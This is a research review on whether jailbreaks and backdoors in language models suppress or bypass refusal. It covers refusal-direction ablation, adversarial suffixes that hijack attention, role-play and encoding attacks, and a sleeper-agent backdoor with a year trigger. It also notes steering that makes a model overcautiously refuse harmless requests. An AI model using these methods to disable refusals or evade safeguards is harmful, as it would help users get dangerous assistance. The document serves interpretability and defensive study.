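# Do Jailbreaks and Backdoors Suppress a Language Model's Refusal or Bypass It?

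## How a model refuses, and what suppressing or bypassing refusal would mean

A language model refuses when it declines a request. Developers train chat models to do this so that a person who asks for help with a poisoning gets an apology and no instructions. The training mostly works on plainly worded requests. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a safety-trained model to answer a request it would refuse if the user asked plainly. A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has trained into a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard laboratory example, a "sleeper agent" model that behaves normally when the context gives the year as 2023 and follows a hidden, dangerous policy when it gives 2024.

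Successful jailbreaks and backdoors look alike from the outside, because in each case the model gives a helpful answer to a harmful request. The causes inside the model could be quite different. The prompt may weaken whatever internal signal produces refusals. The model may never classify the request as harmful, so there is no signal to weaken. Or the signal may be at full strength while something else determines the output. The right fix depends on the cause. If the model doesn't detect the harm, strengthening the refusal signal will help little. Improving harm detection is also of little use when the model already detects the harm and answers anyway.

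### How a transformer produces an answer

Nearly all chat models are transformers, neural networks that write text one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time. The model turns each token of its input into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the vector and adds to it. This running vector, kept at each token position, is called the residual stream.

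A layer has two parts. The attention part consists of many heads working in parallel, and each head looks back over earlier positions and copies selected information forward to the current one. The other part, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the whole layer as two additions. Leaving out some bookkeeping, if x is the vector at one position as it enters the layer, then

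a = x + Attention(x and the vectors at all earlier positions)

new x = a + MLP(a)

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities. The software picks a token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text.

Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier attention heads and MLPs. Researchers can therefore measure how much one head contributed to the result, or subtract its contribution and see what changes. Each token position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so no position before the end of the request can hold information about all of it. Any disposition to refuse has to be in the vectors by the time the model picks the first word of its response.

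A chat model receives each message inside a chat template, a fixed pattern of special tokens, hidden from users, that mark where the user's turn begins and ends and where the assistant's turn begins. The template tokens after the request are the assistant-start tokens, the last ones the model reads before it answers. (Arditi and colleagues count every template token after the request, while other papers leave out the one that closes the user's turn.) These tokens are the same for every request and carry no content of their own, so it is a little surprising that they affect refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) began the research for *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* with an observation they report in a forum post of the same title, that an instruction-tuned model refuses far fewer harmful requests when the template tokens after the request are removed. This suggests that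 the model uses those positions to bring together what it has computed about the request before it starts its reply.

### Refusal as a chain

A model learns language by predicting the next token in a large body of text. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. Typically, people or another model judge its answers, and the training makes the preferred answers more likely. Because this training rewards outputs without specifying how the model should arrive at a refusal internally, researchers have to discover the mechanism afterwards.

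*SafeEvo* (2026) found that models with only pretraining already refused 15% to 48% of harmful queries. The same study isolated a small set of components in each model, with under 1% of the parameters, that refused every harmful query in a test set unlike the data used to find them. Safety training may well strengthen a refusal mechanism that pretraining has already partly formed.

Put in order, a successful refusal needs five things to happen:

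1. The model recognises harm: by the end of the request, the residual stream carries the information that this is a harmful request.
2. It passes that on, mainly through attention heads, to the assistant-start tokens.
3. A refusal signal rises there. Arditi and colleagues identified it with a single direction in the residual stream, the refusal direction.
4. The model opens with a refusal.
5. It keeps to the refusal as the answer goes on. Safety training whose effect is concentrated in the first few tokens, known as shallow alignment, leaves this link weak.

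Real models are more complicated than this, with several routes running in parallel, but there is evidence that the early links are separate. Zhao and colleagues compared the model's internal states at the last token of the request with those at the last token of the template. At the end of the request, the states for harmful requests grouped together whether or not the model went on to refuse them. By the end of the template, the states grouped by whether the model would refuse, so harmful requests it would accept sat with the harmless ones.

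The link from recognition to refusal is the least familiar, and *How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) studied it most directly. Frank started from an earlier comparison of four models on politically sensitive questions in Chinese. Sensitivity could be read from inside all four with 94% to 99% accuracy, yet one produced propaganda in 94% of cases and another gave accurate answers in 88%. All four had detected the topic but responded to it differently. Frank then looked for the parts that turn detection into refusal and found a single attention head, one of 1,152 in the model Qwen3-8B, at layer 17, just after the detection signal forms at layers 15 and 16. This head acts as a gate, and later heads amplify what it starts. Disabling it weakened five of the six later heads that Frank tested.

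The link between recognizing harm and refusing has a lot of redundancy, so it doesn't work like a single switch. In another model, Phi-4-mini, disabling the corresponding gate head left refusals at 30 out of 30, and intervening on 26 heads across many layers still left 18.

### Suppression, non-engagement and override

The chain suggests two measurements. A harm reading, taken over the request, shows whether the model represents the request as harmful. A refusal reading, taken at the assistant-start tokens, shows whether the signal that normally produces a refusal is present. Each reading can be high or low, where "high" means close to its value when the same request is asked plainly.

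In suppression, the model registers the harm, but its refusal signal is weaker than for the plain request. In non-engagement, the model does not register the harm in time, so the refusal signal never arises. In override, the refusal signal is present, but something else determines the output. Bypass covers both non-engagement and override. Non-engagement also gives a low refusal reading, but it counts as bypass because nothing acted against the refusal signal; the mechanism that produces the signal received no input.

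| Account | Harm reading | Refusal reading | What should restore refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression | High | Low | Raising the refusal signal; raising the harm signal further should do little |
| Non-engagement | Low, or high only once the answer is under way | Low | Raising the harm signal early enough, which should bring the refusal signal up with it; raising the refusal signal directly should also work |
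| Override | Usually high | High | Removing whatever competes with the signal; a stronger refusal signal should help only if the push is large |

The last column lists predictions that follow from the definitions, not results. A low refusal reading fits both suppression and non-engagement. So does a successful repair, because adding the refusal signal back should produce a refusal in either case. A study that reports only these two findings about a jailbreak therefore can't distinguish suppression from non-engagement. That also requires a harm reading taken before the answer begins.

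Attacks do seem to fall in different parts of this grid. *HARC* (2026) took both readings for three of them. Under DAN, a well-known role-play prompt, the harm reading stayed high and the refusal reading fell. Under CodeAttack, which presents a request as a programming task, both fell, and the prompts landed close to benign ones. Under PAIR, in which a second model keeps rewriting the prompt, the harm reading went negative while the refusal reading was active. The attack still succeeded, so it counts as override here, though without the high harm reading one would expect. *HARC* describes all three as forms of suppression, using the word more loosely than this report does.

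How low is low? Few papers use a threshold, and the better ones measure against the plain request. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, pair every harmful request with a benign one on the same topic, and subtract the average internal state for the benign requests from the average for the harmful ones. They do this once for plain requests, giving a contrast r, and once for the same requests inside a role-play prompt, giving a contrast d. The score is

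(d · r) / (r · r)

where the dot stands for the usual product of two vectors. A score near one means that the difference between harmful and benign has kept its strength along the original direction, and a score near zero means that it has all but gone. Suppression would show up as a score that stays high over the request and drops at the assistant-start tokens.

This score deserves some suspicion because both readings come from the same contrast, harmful against benign, and differ only in position. Calling one "harm" and the other "refusal" is an interpretation, supported by evidence about what each signal does.

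### Reading a signal, changing it, replacing it

The usual tool for reading a model's activations is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from them, such as whether a request is harmful. If a simple probe succeeds on new examples, the activations contain that information in an accessible form, but the model may not use it. Barez and colleagues point out that activations can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses, and that a probe may have learned something that only correlates with the property. High accuracy can also be misleading. Frank found that political probes could reach 100% accuracy, but so could probes trained on shuffled labels. The two differed only when the test used a category of question absent from training, where the shuffled-label probes fell to chance and the real ones scored 91% to 100%.

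A detector can work without identifying why refusal failed. Barez and colleagues recount how MacDiarmid and colleagues flagged the triggered inputs of a sleeper agent almost perfectly, using a direction they had built from a generic yes-or-no question about doing something dangerous. To find the cause of the failure, researchers have to intervene on the model and observe what changes.

One way to interfere is to remove or add a signal along a chosen direction. If r is a direction of length one and x an activation, directional ablation replaces x with

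x − (x · r) r

which erases the part of x that lies along r and leaves the rest alone. Steering does the reverse and adds some multiple of a vector to x. When ablation stops refusals, the model needed that direction in order to refuse; when steering makes it refuse harmless requests, the direction is enough to cause refusal. The same logic applies to whole components. *SafeEvo* zeroed the outputs of its small refusal circuit and refusal fell to between 0% and 0.63%, with an equally large random set of components as the comparison.

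Neither result is a full explanation. A vector strong enough to change behaviour may affect several features at once, or work through a mechanism the model would never use by itself. Barez and colleagues therefore treat steering only as evidence of causal influence. Negative results are even weaker evidence, because removing a signal may change nothing if the model has a second copy of it.

The remaining method, activation replacement or "patching", uses the model's own states instead of a constructed vector. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with an example about landmarks. A researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" and replaces the activation at one chosen place with the saved one. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, that place carries information about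 which landmark is meant. Because the prompts differ only in the landmark, the test leaves out everything they share, such as the language or the fact that the sentence is about a location. Erasing the activation would disturb these shared features too.

For refusal, the two runs are the plain request and the jailbreak. Copying states from the plain run into the jailbreak run tests whether those states are enough to restore refusal. Copying in the other direction tests whether refusal depends on them. Heimersheim and Nanda warn against treating the two tests as mirror images. If refusal requires two components together, restoring only one does not bring it back, but breaking either one removes it. If either component is enough, restoring one brings refusal back, but breaking only one does not remove it. Models also have backup components that take over when the main one fails; in work that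 Heimersheim and Nanda cite, these compensated for about 70% of the lost effect.

Chowdhury and colleagues found this asymmetry in Llama-3.1-8B. They took role-play prompts and replaced the outputs of three attention heads with the outputs from the same prompts without the fictional scenario. Harmful compliance fell by 56 percentage points. When they instead put the head outputs from the role-play prompts into prompts without the scenario, compliance rose by only 20.5 points. So the jailbreak depends heavily on those heads, but they cannot produce most of its effect by themselves.

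The override account depends on this kind of test more than the other accounts do. It requires evidence that the refusal signal still affects the output under the attack, and preferably evidence of what outweighs it. A high refusal reading alongside a harmful answer is not enough, because the reading may follow a direction that no longer affects the output in that context.

### What behaviour alone had suggested

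The distinction between suppressing and bypassing refusal predates the measurements. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) could only send prompts to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3 and label the replies. From those results, they proposed two ways in which safety training fails.

They called the first "competing objectives." A chat model is trained to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can make these goals conflict. One family of attacks asks the model to begin with a cheerful phrase of agreement, which makes a refusal very unlikely to follow. With this attack, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 22% of 32 prompts, compared with 6% when the phrase was a neutral greeting. Another family sets rules that forbid the usual wording of refusals. It succeeded on 25% of the prompts, and on none when the rules were reversed.

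The second failure is called mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can understand some inputs that it has never learned to refuse. The clearest example was a request in Base64, a common way of encoding data as letters and digits. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 34% of such prompts and Claude v1.3 to 38%. The rate for the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo was 3%, mostly because it could not read them. Combining both kinds of attack worked best by a wide margin, at 94% on GPT-4. Both terms are still in use, and *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) bases its tests on mismatched generalization by combining techniques that a model resists individually.

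Mismatched generalization sounds like non-engagement, since Wei and colleagues describe a model that responds "without safety considerations". But in the Base64 case, GPT-4 may have missed the harm, or it may have decoded the request, registered the harm and failed to pass that information on. Competing objectives could be either suppression or override. A rule against apologetic wording might weaken the refusal signal itself, or it might leave the signal intact and block the words that would express it, and the reply would look the same. Wei and colleagues call this attack "refusal suppression", but the name describes what the prompt asks for, not what happens to the model's internal signal. They acknowledged that without access to the models' internals they could confirm their hypotheses only indirectly, and they left a mechanistic account of safety training to others.

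Refusals are no easier to interpret from outside than compliance is. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) sent four small open models harmful requests written in look-alike characters. They also sent harmless requests written the same way, which such tests usually omit. Llama-3.1-8B refused 99% of the harmful requests and 99% of the harmless ones, whereas in plain text it had refused 92% of the harmful requests and 10% of the harmless ones. Without the harmless requests, its refusals of the disguised text would have looked like excellent safety.

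## The refusal direction and how adversarial suffixes weaken it

Wei and colleagues had to infer what went on inside GPT-4 from its replies. Researchers can examine the internals of open models directly, because anyone can download their weights. Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families. In each model, they found a single direction in the residual stream on which refusals depend. They then used that direction to examine one jailbreak in a small experiment.

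### Finding the direction

The method, difference-in-means, needs only averages and a subtraction. For each model, Arditi and colleagues took 128 harmful instructions and 128 harmless ones, and saved the residual stream at every layer for each template token after the request. Write μ for the mean of the harmful vectors at one layer and token position, and ν for the mean of the harmless ones. The candidate vector for that spot is

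r = μ − ν

Each candidate refusal direction is a vector from the model's average activation on harmless prompts to its average activation on harmful ones. There is one candidate for each layer and token position, so a model with 30 layers and five token positions yields 150. The researchers tested each candidate on a further 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts. They looked for one that stopped refusals when removed, caused refusals when added, and otherwise changed the model's behaviour as little as possible.

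To remove the direction, they rescaled r to length one and used directional ablation, which subtracts r(r·x) from each activation x. Suppose the residual stream had only two numbers, averaging (3.5, 4) on harmful prompts and (0.5, 4) on harmless ones. The difference is (3, 0), which rescales to r = (1, 0). For a harmful prompt with x = (3, 4), r·x is 3, and subtracting 3 × (1, 0) leaves (0, 4).

Activation addition, a form of steering, keeps the original length and adds the whole difference:

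x′ = x + (μ − ν)

In the toy case, this moves the average harmless prompt from (0.5, 4) to (3.5, 4), where the average harmful prompt lies. The shift is therefore about as large as the gap the model itself produces between harmless and harmful prompts.

In the real models, Arditi and colleagues ablated the direction at every layer and token position, after both attention and the MLP, so that no later component could restore it. When they instead added the direction, they did so only at the layer it came from, again at every token position.

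Without any intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful test instructions. Ablating the refusal direction sharply reduced refusals and produced unsafe answers. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that the poses could strain the body. The team checked answers for stock phrases of apology and also used a separate safety classifier to detect harmful content, because a garbled reply contains no apology but doesn't comply either. Ablation mostly preserved the models' other abilities, but scores consistently fell on TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions.

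What the direction represents is less clear. Arditi and colleagues chose it for its effect on refusal, but they computed it from harmful and harmless prompts, and in their data the model refused the harmful ones and answered the rest. A vector for "this is dangerous" would pass the same tests as a vector for "decline this", provided that the first reliably leads to the second. They say as much themselves: "refusal direction" is a name for what the vector does, and it could stand for harm, for danger or for nothing with a simple description. (Later work measured a separate harmfulness direction.)

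### One suffix on one model

An adversarial suffix is a short string of tokens, usually gibberish, that an attacker appends to a harmful request. A search program finds the suffix by altering tokens and keeping the changes that make the model more likely to begin its reply by agreeing. The best-known program of this kind is GCG.

Arditi and colleagues tested one adversarial suffix that worked on Qwen 1.8B Chat, the smallest model in their study. They collected 128 harmful instructions that the model refused without a suffix, and ran each one unchanged, with the adversarial suffix, and with a new random suffix of the same length. The random suffix was a check on whether any extra text at the end of a prompt would disturb the signal.

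The researchers measured the cosine similarity between the residual stream and the refusal direction at each layer, at the last token before the answer. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors regardless of their lengths, and is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The similarity was high for harmful requests, both alone and with a random suffix. With the adversarial suffix, it dropped to about the level measured on 128 harmless instructions.

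They then looked for the source of the drop by projecting each head's output onto the refusal direction, which gives that head's direct contribution to the signal. For the eight heads that contributed most on plain harmful requests, this contribution fell steeply under the adversarial suffix but not under random suffixes. A shift in attention may explain the drop. From the last token, these heads normally attend to the request, but with the adversarial suffix they attended to the suffix instead, which Arditi and colleagues call hijacking. A head's attention weights sum to one, so more weight on the suffix leaves less for everything else.

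They caution that their analysis covers only one model and one suffix. It is also observational. They measured a drop in the refusal direction and a shift in attention, but did not reverse the shift to see whether refusal returned.

### Cutting the suffix off

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, ran that test on a much larger scale. They generated 1,200 suffixes for Gemma2-2B and paired them with 741 harmful instructions. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the instructions, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%.

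Ben-Tov and colleagues sampled 1,000 successful attacks and blocked attention between chosen groups of tokens at all layers. When they prevented the assistant-start tokens from attending to the suffix, nearly every jailbreak failed. Preventing other tokens from attending to it, such as the opening words of the answer, defeated only some. To check whether the first block worked merely by stopping the suffix from producing an initial word of agreement, they wrote an agreeable opening into the answer themselves. For most suffixes, the block still defeated over 60% of the attacks.

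The converse experiment used 300 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair contained the same instruction, but one attack failed and the other succeeded. Copying the attention outputs at the assistant-start tokens from the successful run into the failed run turned most of the failures into jailbreaks. The attention outputs at those tokens are thus necessary for the attack and usually sufficient.

To measure how far the suffix takes over, they split the attention output at the last token into the parts that come from different stretches of the prompt. If y is the whole output at one layer and p the part that comes from the suffix, then the suffix's share is

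(p · y) / (y · y)

and the shares of all the stretches sum to one. GCG suffixes had over one and a half times the share of other kinds of added text, including handwritten instructions that demand a cooperative answer. In one example, the request's own share began to fade after layer 7, and the suffix dominated from about layer 15. Suffixes that worked on more instructions also tended to take a larger share, with a rank correlation of 0.55 at layer 20. The same trend appeared among attempts that the model refused, so hijacking comes in degrees and does not guarantee success.

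Ben-Tov and colleagues also tried a repair. They ranked the contributions from the user's text to the assistant-start tokens by attention weight and shrank the top 1% to a tenth of their size. On prompts chosen so that about 60% of attacks succeeded without the repair, the success rate fell to 9% on Gemma2, 16% on Qwen2.5 and 24% on Llama-3.1, while scores on two general tests dropped by about two points at most. The repair doesn't restore any attention to the request. If the request's contribution had fallen to nothing, shrinking the suffix's contribution would have left little to trigger a refusal. So some of the request's contribution probably still gets through, and the suffix outweighs it. This inference is uncertain because a useless answer also counts as a failed attack, so some of the drop may not come from refusals.

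### Does the model still register the harm?

Hijacking looks at first like non-engagement, not suppression, since heads that no longer attend to the request have nothing to react to.

The model's architecture rules out the simplest version of that account. The suffix comes after the request, and no position can draw on later ones, so the vectors over the request are identical with or without the suffix. A harm reading taken from those vectors therefore cannot fall under attack. The refusal reading does fall, and by the definitions given earlier, this combination is suppression.

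"Suppression" is a slightly awkward label here, because in Arditi and colleagues' account nothing pushes down on the refusal signal. The heads that would write it receive less information from the request, so the failure occurs at the second link of the chain, where information about harm passes to the assistant-start tokens. Those tokens may also help recognise harm, using information from the request that now barely reaches them. Identical vectors guarantee that this information is present, but not that the model has already classed it as harmful. Still, refusals came back when Ben-Tov and colleagues blocked the suffix, which could not have happened if the information had been missing.

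An earlier result in *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) appears to contradict Arditi and colleagues. Zou and colleagues tested whether Vicuna-13B complies with jailbreaks because it misclassifies the requests as safe. They paired 64 harmful instructions with 64 benign ones, subtracted the activations within each pair, and found the axis along which these differences varied most. Activations along this axis distinguished new harmful instructions from harmless ones with over 90% accuracy. Adding a handwritten jailbreak reduced refusals of harmful instructions from 99% to 65%, and adding an adversarial suffix reduced them to 16%, but the accuracy stayed above 90% in both cases. Zou and colleagues concluded that the model has a consistent concept of harmfulness and that something else accounts for its compliance.

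Arditi and colleagues point out the contrast with their own finding, but both results can be true. Accuracy measures whether harmful prompts still score higher than harmless ones, not by how much. Suppose harmless prompts score about 1 and harmful ones about 10, and a suffix lowers the harmful scores to 4. A classifier with a threshold of 2 still gets every case right, even though the harmful scores have fallen by more than half. The two teams also used different models, suffixes and axes. One team chose its axis to track harm and the other to control refusal.

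Zou and colleagues strengthened the harm signal by adding their vector, which raised refusals under the suffix from 16% to 81%. A conditional version, which pushes each activation further in whichever direction it already leans, raised them to 83%. With either version, the model still followed 92% of harmless instructions. If the suffix purely suppressed refusal, a stronger harm signal should do little, so this looks more like a weakened connection that a stronger signal can still get through. But their vector also comes from contrasting harmful prompts with harmless ones. Adding it may have injected some of the refusal signal, and these results can't distinguish that explanation from a weakened connection.

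With an adversarial suffix, a harmful prompt can resemble a harmless one along the refusal direction but be quite unlike it along other directions. *From Stories to Features* (2026) compared the model's state at the last token before the response with and without GCG suffixes, using vectors for many named concepts. Across models, the suffixes moved the state towards concepts such as generating harmful content and disclosing secrets. In Qwen3-8B, one of the three largest shifts was towards fulfilling a request in cipher. These measurements show what the state resembles, but they don't establish that any of these concepts causes the answer.

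### Separate readings for harm and refusal

The cleanest comparison would measure harm and refusal with different tools, and sparse autoencoders offer one way to do this. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to express a model's activations as combinations of a few units from a very large set. Each unit, or feature, is inactive most of the time and often represents a recognisable concept.

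In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) searched Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B for features that refusals depend on, separately for each of seven categories of harm. They treated the features common to all seven categories as refusal features (seven in Gemma, ten in Llama) and those specific to certain categories as harm features. They found that the harm features contribute to activating the refusal features. Suppressing the harm features reduced the activity of the refusal features by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama, while suppressing a much larger number of random features reduced it by 5% and 19%.

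They next took jailbreaks that reword a harmful request to disguise it, and had another model restate each one plainly. They kept the cases where the plain version led to a refusal. The table shows how much each kind of feature fell from the plain version to the disguised one.

| Model | Response to the disguised request | Fall in refusal features | Fall in harm features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Complied | 73% | 49% |
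| Gemma-2-2B | Refused | 18% | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Complied | 40% | 10% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Refused | 10% | 5% |

In Llama, the harm features stayed nearly intact while the refusal features became much less active, as suppression predicts. Gemma is harder to classify because its harm features also lost half their activity. Yeo and colleagues traced the large differences mainly to the final template tokens, which again suggests that the information fades on its way to the answer. Unlike adding a suffix, rewording changes the request itself, so the harm reading over the request can fall.

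They also tested readable suffixes that frame the request as fiction or satire. These lowered the refusal features by 72% in Gemma and 35% in Llama. In one Gemma example, a single framing word caused most of the drop, and with that word present, forcing the harm features down made little further difference. The word seems to have cut the same connection that the harm features use. But one example is weak evidence for this, and sorting features by how many categories they serve only roughly separates harm from refusal.

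### Is refusal one direction?

All these readings assume that researchers know which directions in the model's activations to measure. If refusal depends on several directions, a drop along one of them might matter less than it seems to.

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of averaging over prompts. They started with a random vector and adjusted it towards three goals: ablating it should make the model answer harmful requests, adding it should make the model refuse harmless ones, and ablating it should leave answers to harmless requests unchanged. The resulting directions controlled refusal about as well as those found by difference-in-means, or better, and did less damage, with a drop in TruthfulQA performance that was 40% smaller on average.

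They then looked for whole regions of such directions. Given vectors b₁ to bₙ at right angles to one another, they considered every combination

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ

in which no λ is negative and at least one is positive. With two vectors this gives a wedge, and with more it gives a many-sided cone. Negative weights are excluded because they would turn part of the push against refusal. In each of the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested, they found cones of up to five dimensions in which the sampled directions controlled refusal. The weakest samples got worse as dimensions were added, though less quickly in larger models.

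A five-dimensional cone doesn't imply five separate mechanisms, because perpendicular directions can still affect each other across layers. Ablating one doesn't change the activations' component along the other in the same layer, but later layers transform the residual stream non-linearly. When Wollschläger and colleagues ablated one of two perpendicular refusal directions, the other also weakened in later layers. They therefore proposed a stricter test, representational independence. Two directions pass if ablating either one doesn't change the cosine similarity between the activations and the other direction at any layer.

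Several refusal directions came close to passing, although each new one had a weaker effect than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating them together worked better than ablating any one alone, and ablating four or more worked better than ablating the difference-in-means direction. This is decent evidence that the model has several partly separate routes to refusal. However, Wollschläger and colleagues acknowledge that they trained all the directions towards the same target answers. They had produced those answers by intervening on the difference-in-means direction, so the search may have favoured variants of a single mechanism.

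Adversarial suffixes can also weaken the refusal signal along these other directions. A search for suffixes that lower the signal along one of the independent directions found some that did so substantially and jailbroke the model 36% of the time. A difference-in-means reading might not detect this weakening.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal, from refusing hate speech to refusing questions that lack necessary information. Most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.4 to 0.6, yet steering along any of the 11 had nearly the same effect: it raised refusals of harmful and harmless requests together. Joad and colleagues liken this shared effect to a single control knob. However, at the strengths they highlight, Gemma refused between 93% and 100% of the benign requests, and interventions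 that make a model refuse nearly everything will look alike.

Their ablation results separate the directions more clearly. On a pool of refused prompts from all the categories, no single-category direction reversed more than 15% of Gemma's refusals. A direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories reversed 81% on Gemma, 87% on Qwen and 70% on Llama. Sparse autoencoder features suggest that this may be because all kinds of refusal share a small core of features, alongside a long tail of features for particular topics and styles. A model's "refusal direction" thus depends partly on which refusals are averaged to compute it. Joad and colleagues tested the mixed direction only on the categories used to compute it, so how well it works on others is unknown.

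The effect of removing the refusal direction also depends on the layer. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) split Gemma-2-9B's refusal direction into a component for harmful requests and another for self-referential ones. Ablating the harm component at layer 9 barely changed compliance with harmful requests, while ablating it at layer 31 clearly raised compliance, though with a wide margin of error. The layer 31 ablation also shifted refusals from the first person to impersonal warnings that the request was dangerous. A refusal measurement at a late layer may therefore partly reflect phrasing, so a drop in it doesn't necessarily mean that the model has become more willing to help.

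Ablating a single direction does not work in at least one model, GPT-OSS-20B, an open model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found that ablating a direction measured at the end of the prompt reversed 4% of refusals on new requests, and ablating one measured at the last token of the reasoning reversed none. Ablating a direction averaged over the whole reasoning removed 88% of refusals, but only by reducing the output to nonsense. Arditi and colleagues had warned that their result might not carry over to untested models.

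### What redundancy does to the claim of suppression

Refusal is also hard to locate in a specific part of the network. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) disabled each of the 336 attention heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B, one at a time, and the refusal rate did not change. Disabling a whole attention layer usually had no effect either. In a 40-layer model, only the first layer, when disabled, lowered the rate much, from 100% to 69%, and the answers also lost coherence. Disabling many layers together ended refusals, but the model then produced the same garbage for benign and harmful prompts. The study did not test the MLPs, so it is evidence only against a compact circuit made of attention heads.

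This is consistent with the effect of directional ablation. Many heads at many layers can write to the same direction, so removing any single head may reduce refusal only slightly even though removing the direction everywhere reduces it greatly.

Refusal may also have backup components. Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, searched the same two models as Yeo and colleagues for small sets of features whose removal turns a refusal into compliance. Many of the features in these sets had been inactive before the ablation, 77 in Llama and 1,656 in Gemma. Leaving the inactive features out of the ablation unexpectedly reduced the number of prompts it jailbroke, from about 600 to 372 in Llama and from about 280 to 103 in Gemma. They concluded that removing the active features had activated the inactive ones, which then restored the refusal.

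The effect on behaviour is real, but in Llama the reawakened features may reflect a disturbance from the ablation more than a reserve refusal mechanism. Of the dormant features there, 74% became active on system tokens, nearly always on the token that marks the beginning of the text. Nothing precedes that token, so it cannot hold any information about the request. Yeo and colleagues therefore left it out of their own search as a likely source of noise. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) gives another reason for caution, citing Rushing and Nanda's finding that self-repair comes partly from layer normalisation, which rescales each vector before the next component receives it. When one contribution disappears, the rest grow in proportion, even without a backup mechanism.

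Even so, refusal is encoded redundantly enough to limit what measuring one direction can prove. If the measured signal falls and the model complies, the fall may have caused the compliance, or it may have accompanied a decisive loss along a direction nobody measured. If the measured signal holds steady and the model complies, the attack may have overridden refusal, or an unmeasured refusal signal may have collapsed. A convincing test of suppression would restore only as much of the signal as the attack removed, while the attack is still present, and check whether the model refuses again. Adding the direction at full strength proves little, since that makes a model refuse even harmless requests, such as questions about yoga.

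Redundancy also limits how an attack can succeed. If disabling any one head leaves refusal intact, a suffix that disturbed only one head would fail. A successful suffix has to affect many routes together, most easily by interfering with an input they share. Hijacking does this by displacing the request's influence on the assistant-start tokens for many heads at once. If suffixes work this way, an ordinary suffix should lower the readings along several independent refusal directions at the same time. Wollschläger and colleagues came closest to testing this, but they selected their suffixes to lower the reading along a particular direction.

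## Recognising harm without refusing

In the data used to compute the refusal direction, the model refuses every harmful request and answers every harmless one, so the data can't show whether the direction represents harm or refusal. Separating the two requires harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses. Zhao and colleagues collected both kinds and found that a model's internal state can mark a request as harmful even when the model answers it.

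### Reading harm and refusal at different tokens

Chat models make both kinds of mistake without any jailbreak, and every request in this experiment was plainly worded. Zhao and colleagues used the requests that the model had handled correctly as reference points. They averaged the internal states for refused harmful requests and, separately, for accepted harmless ones. For the state h of any other request, one version of their score is

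s(h) = cos(h, refused harmful average) − cos(h, accepted harmless average)

where cos is cosine similarity. A positive score means that the state looks more like that of a refused harmful request, and a negative one that it looks more like that of an accepted harmless request.

For both kinds of mistake, the scores at the last token of the request followed the request's harmfulness, while the scores at the last assistant-start token followed whether the model was about to refuse. So a harmless request that the model wrongly refuses scores as harmless at the end of the request, but as something to refuse a few template tokens later.

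Zhao and colleagues repeated the measurement at the last few tokens of the request and at every template token. The last token of the request was the only position where the measurement sorted both kinds of mistake by harmfulness in all the models. A harmfulness reading taken even one token after that may already be mixed up with refusal.

They also raise an objection to their own interpretation, which is that the model may simply misclassify some requests. If it had come to classify a harmful request as harmless by the end of the template, it would answer, and the states there would still be grouped by the model's classification of harm, not by anything specific to refusal. Clustering alone can't rule this out.

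### A question that reverses the usual answer

Zhao and colleagues also steered the models. They built a harmfulness direction by subtracting the average state for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones at the last token of the request. This direction is nearly at right angles to the refusal direction, with a reported cosine similarity of about 0.1 in Llama 2. Yet adding either vector to harmless requests made Qwen2, Llama 2 and Llama 3 refuse them. This would be expected if one vector represents harmfulness and the other refusal, but also if both represent refusal.

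They therefore designed a task in which recognising harm and refusing require opposite words. After the request, they added the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. The model normally refuses harmful requests and agrees to harmless ones, but here it should answer "Certainly" to a harmful request. The table shows how each kind of steering affected the typical answer.

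| Request | No steering | Steering along harmfulness | Adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | "No" | "Certainly" (direction added) | "No" |
| Harmful | "Certainly" | "No" (direction subtracted) | "No" |

The harmfulness direction changed the verdict both ways, which is hard to explain as a push towards particular words. If the vector only promoted refusing words, it would have produced "No" on the harmless request. Nor would the models have refused harmless requests in the earlier test if it only promoted agreement. A vector that makes the request look more harmful to the model would explain both results.

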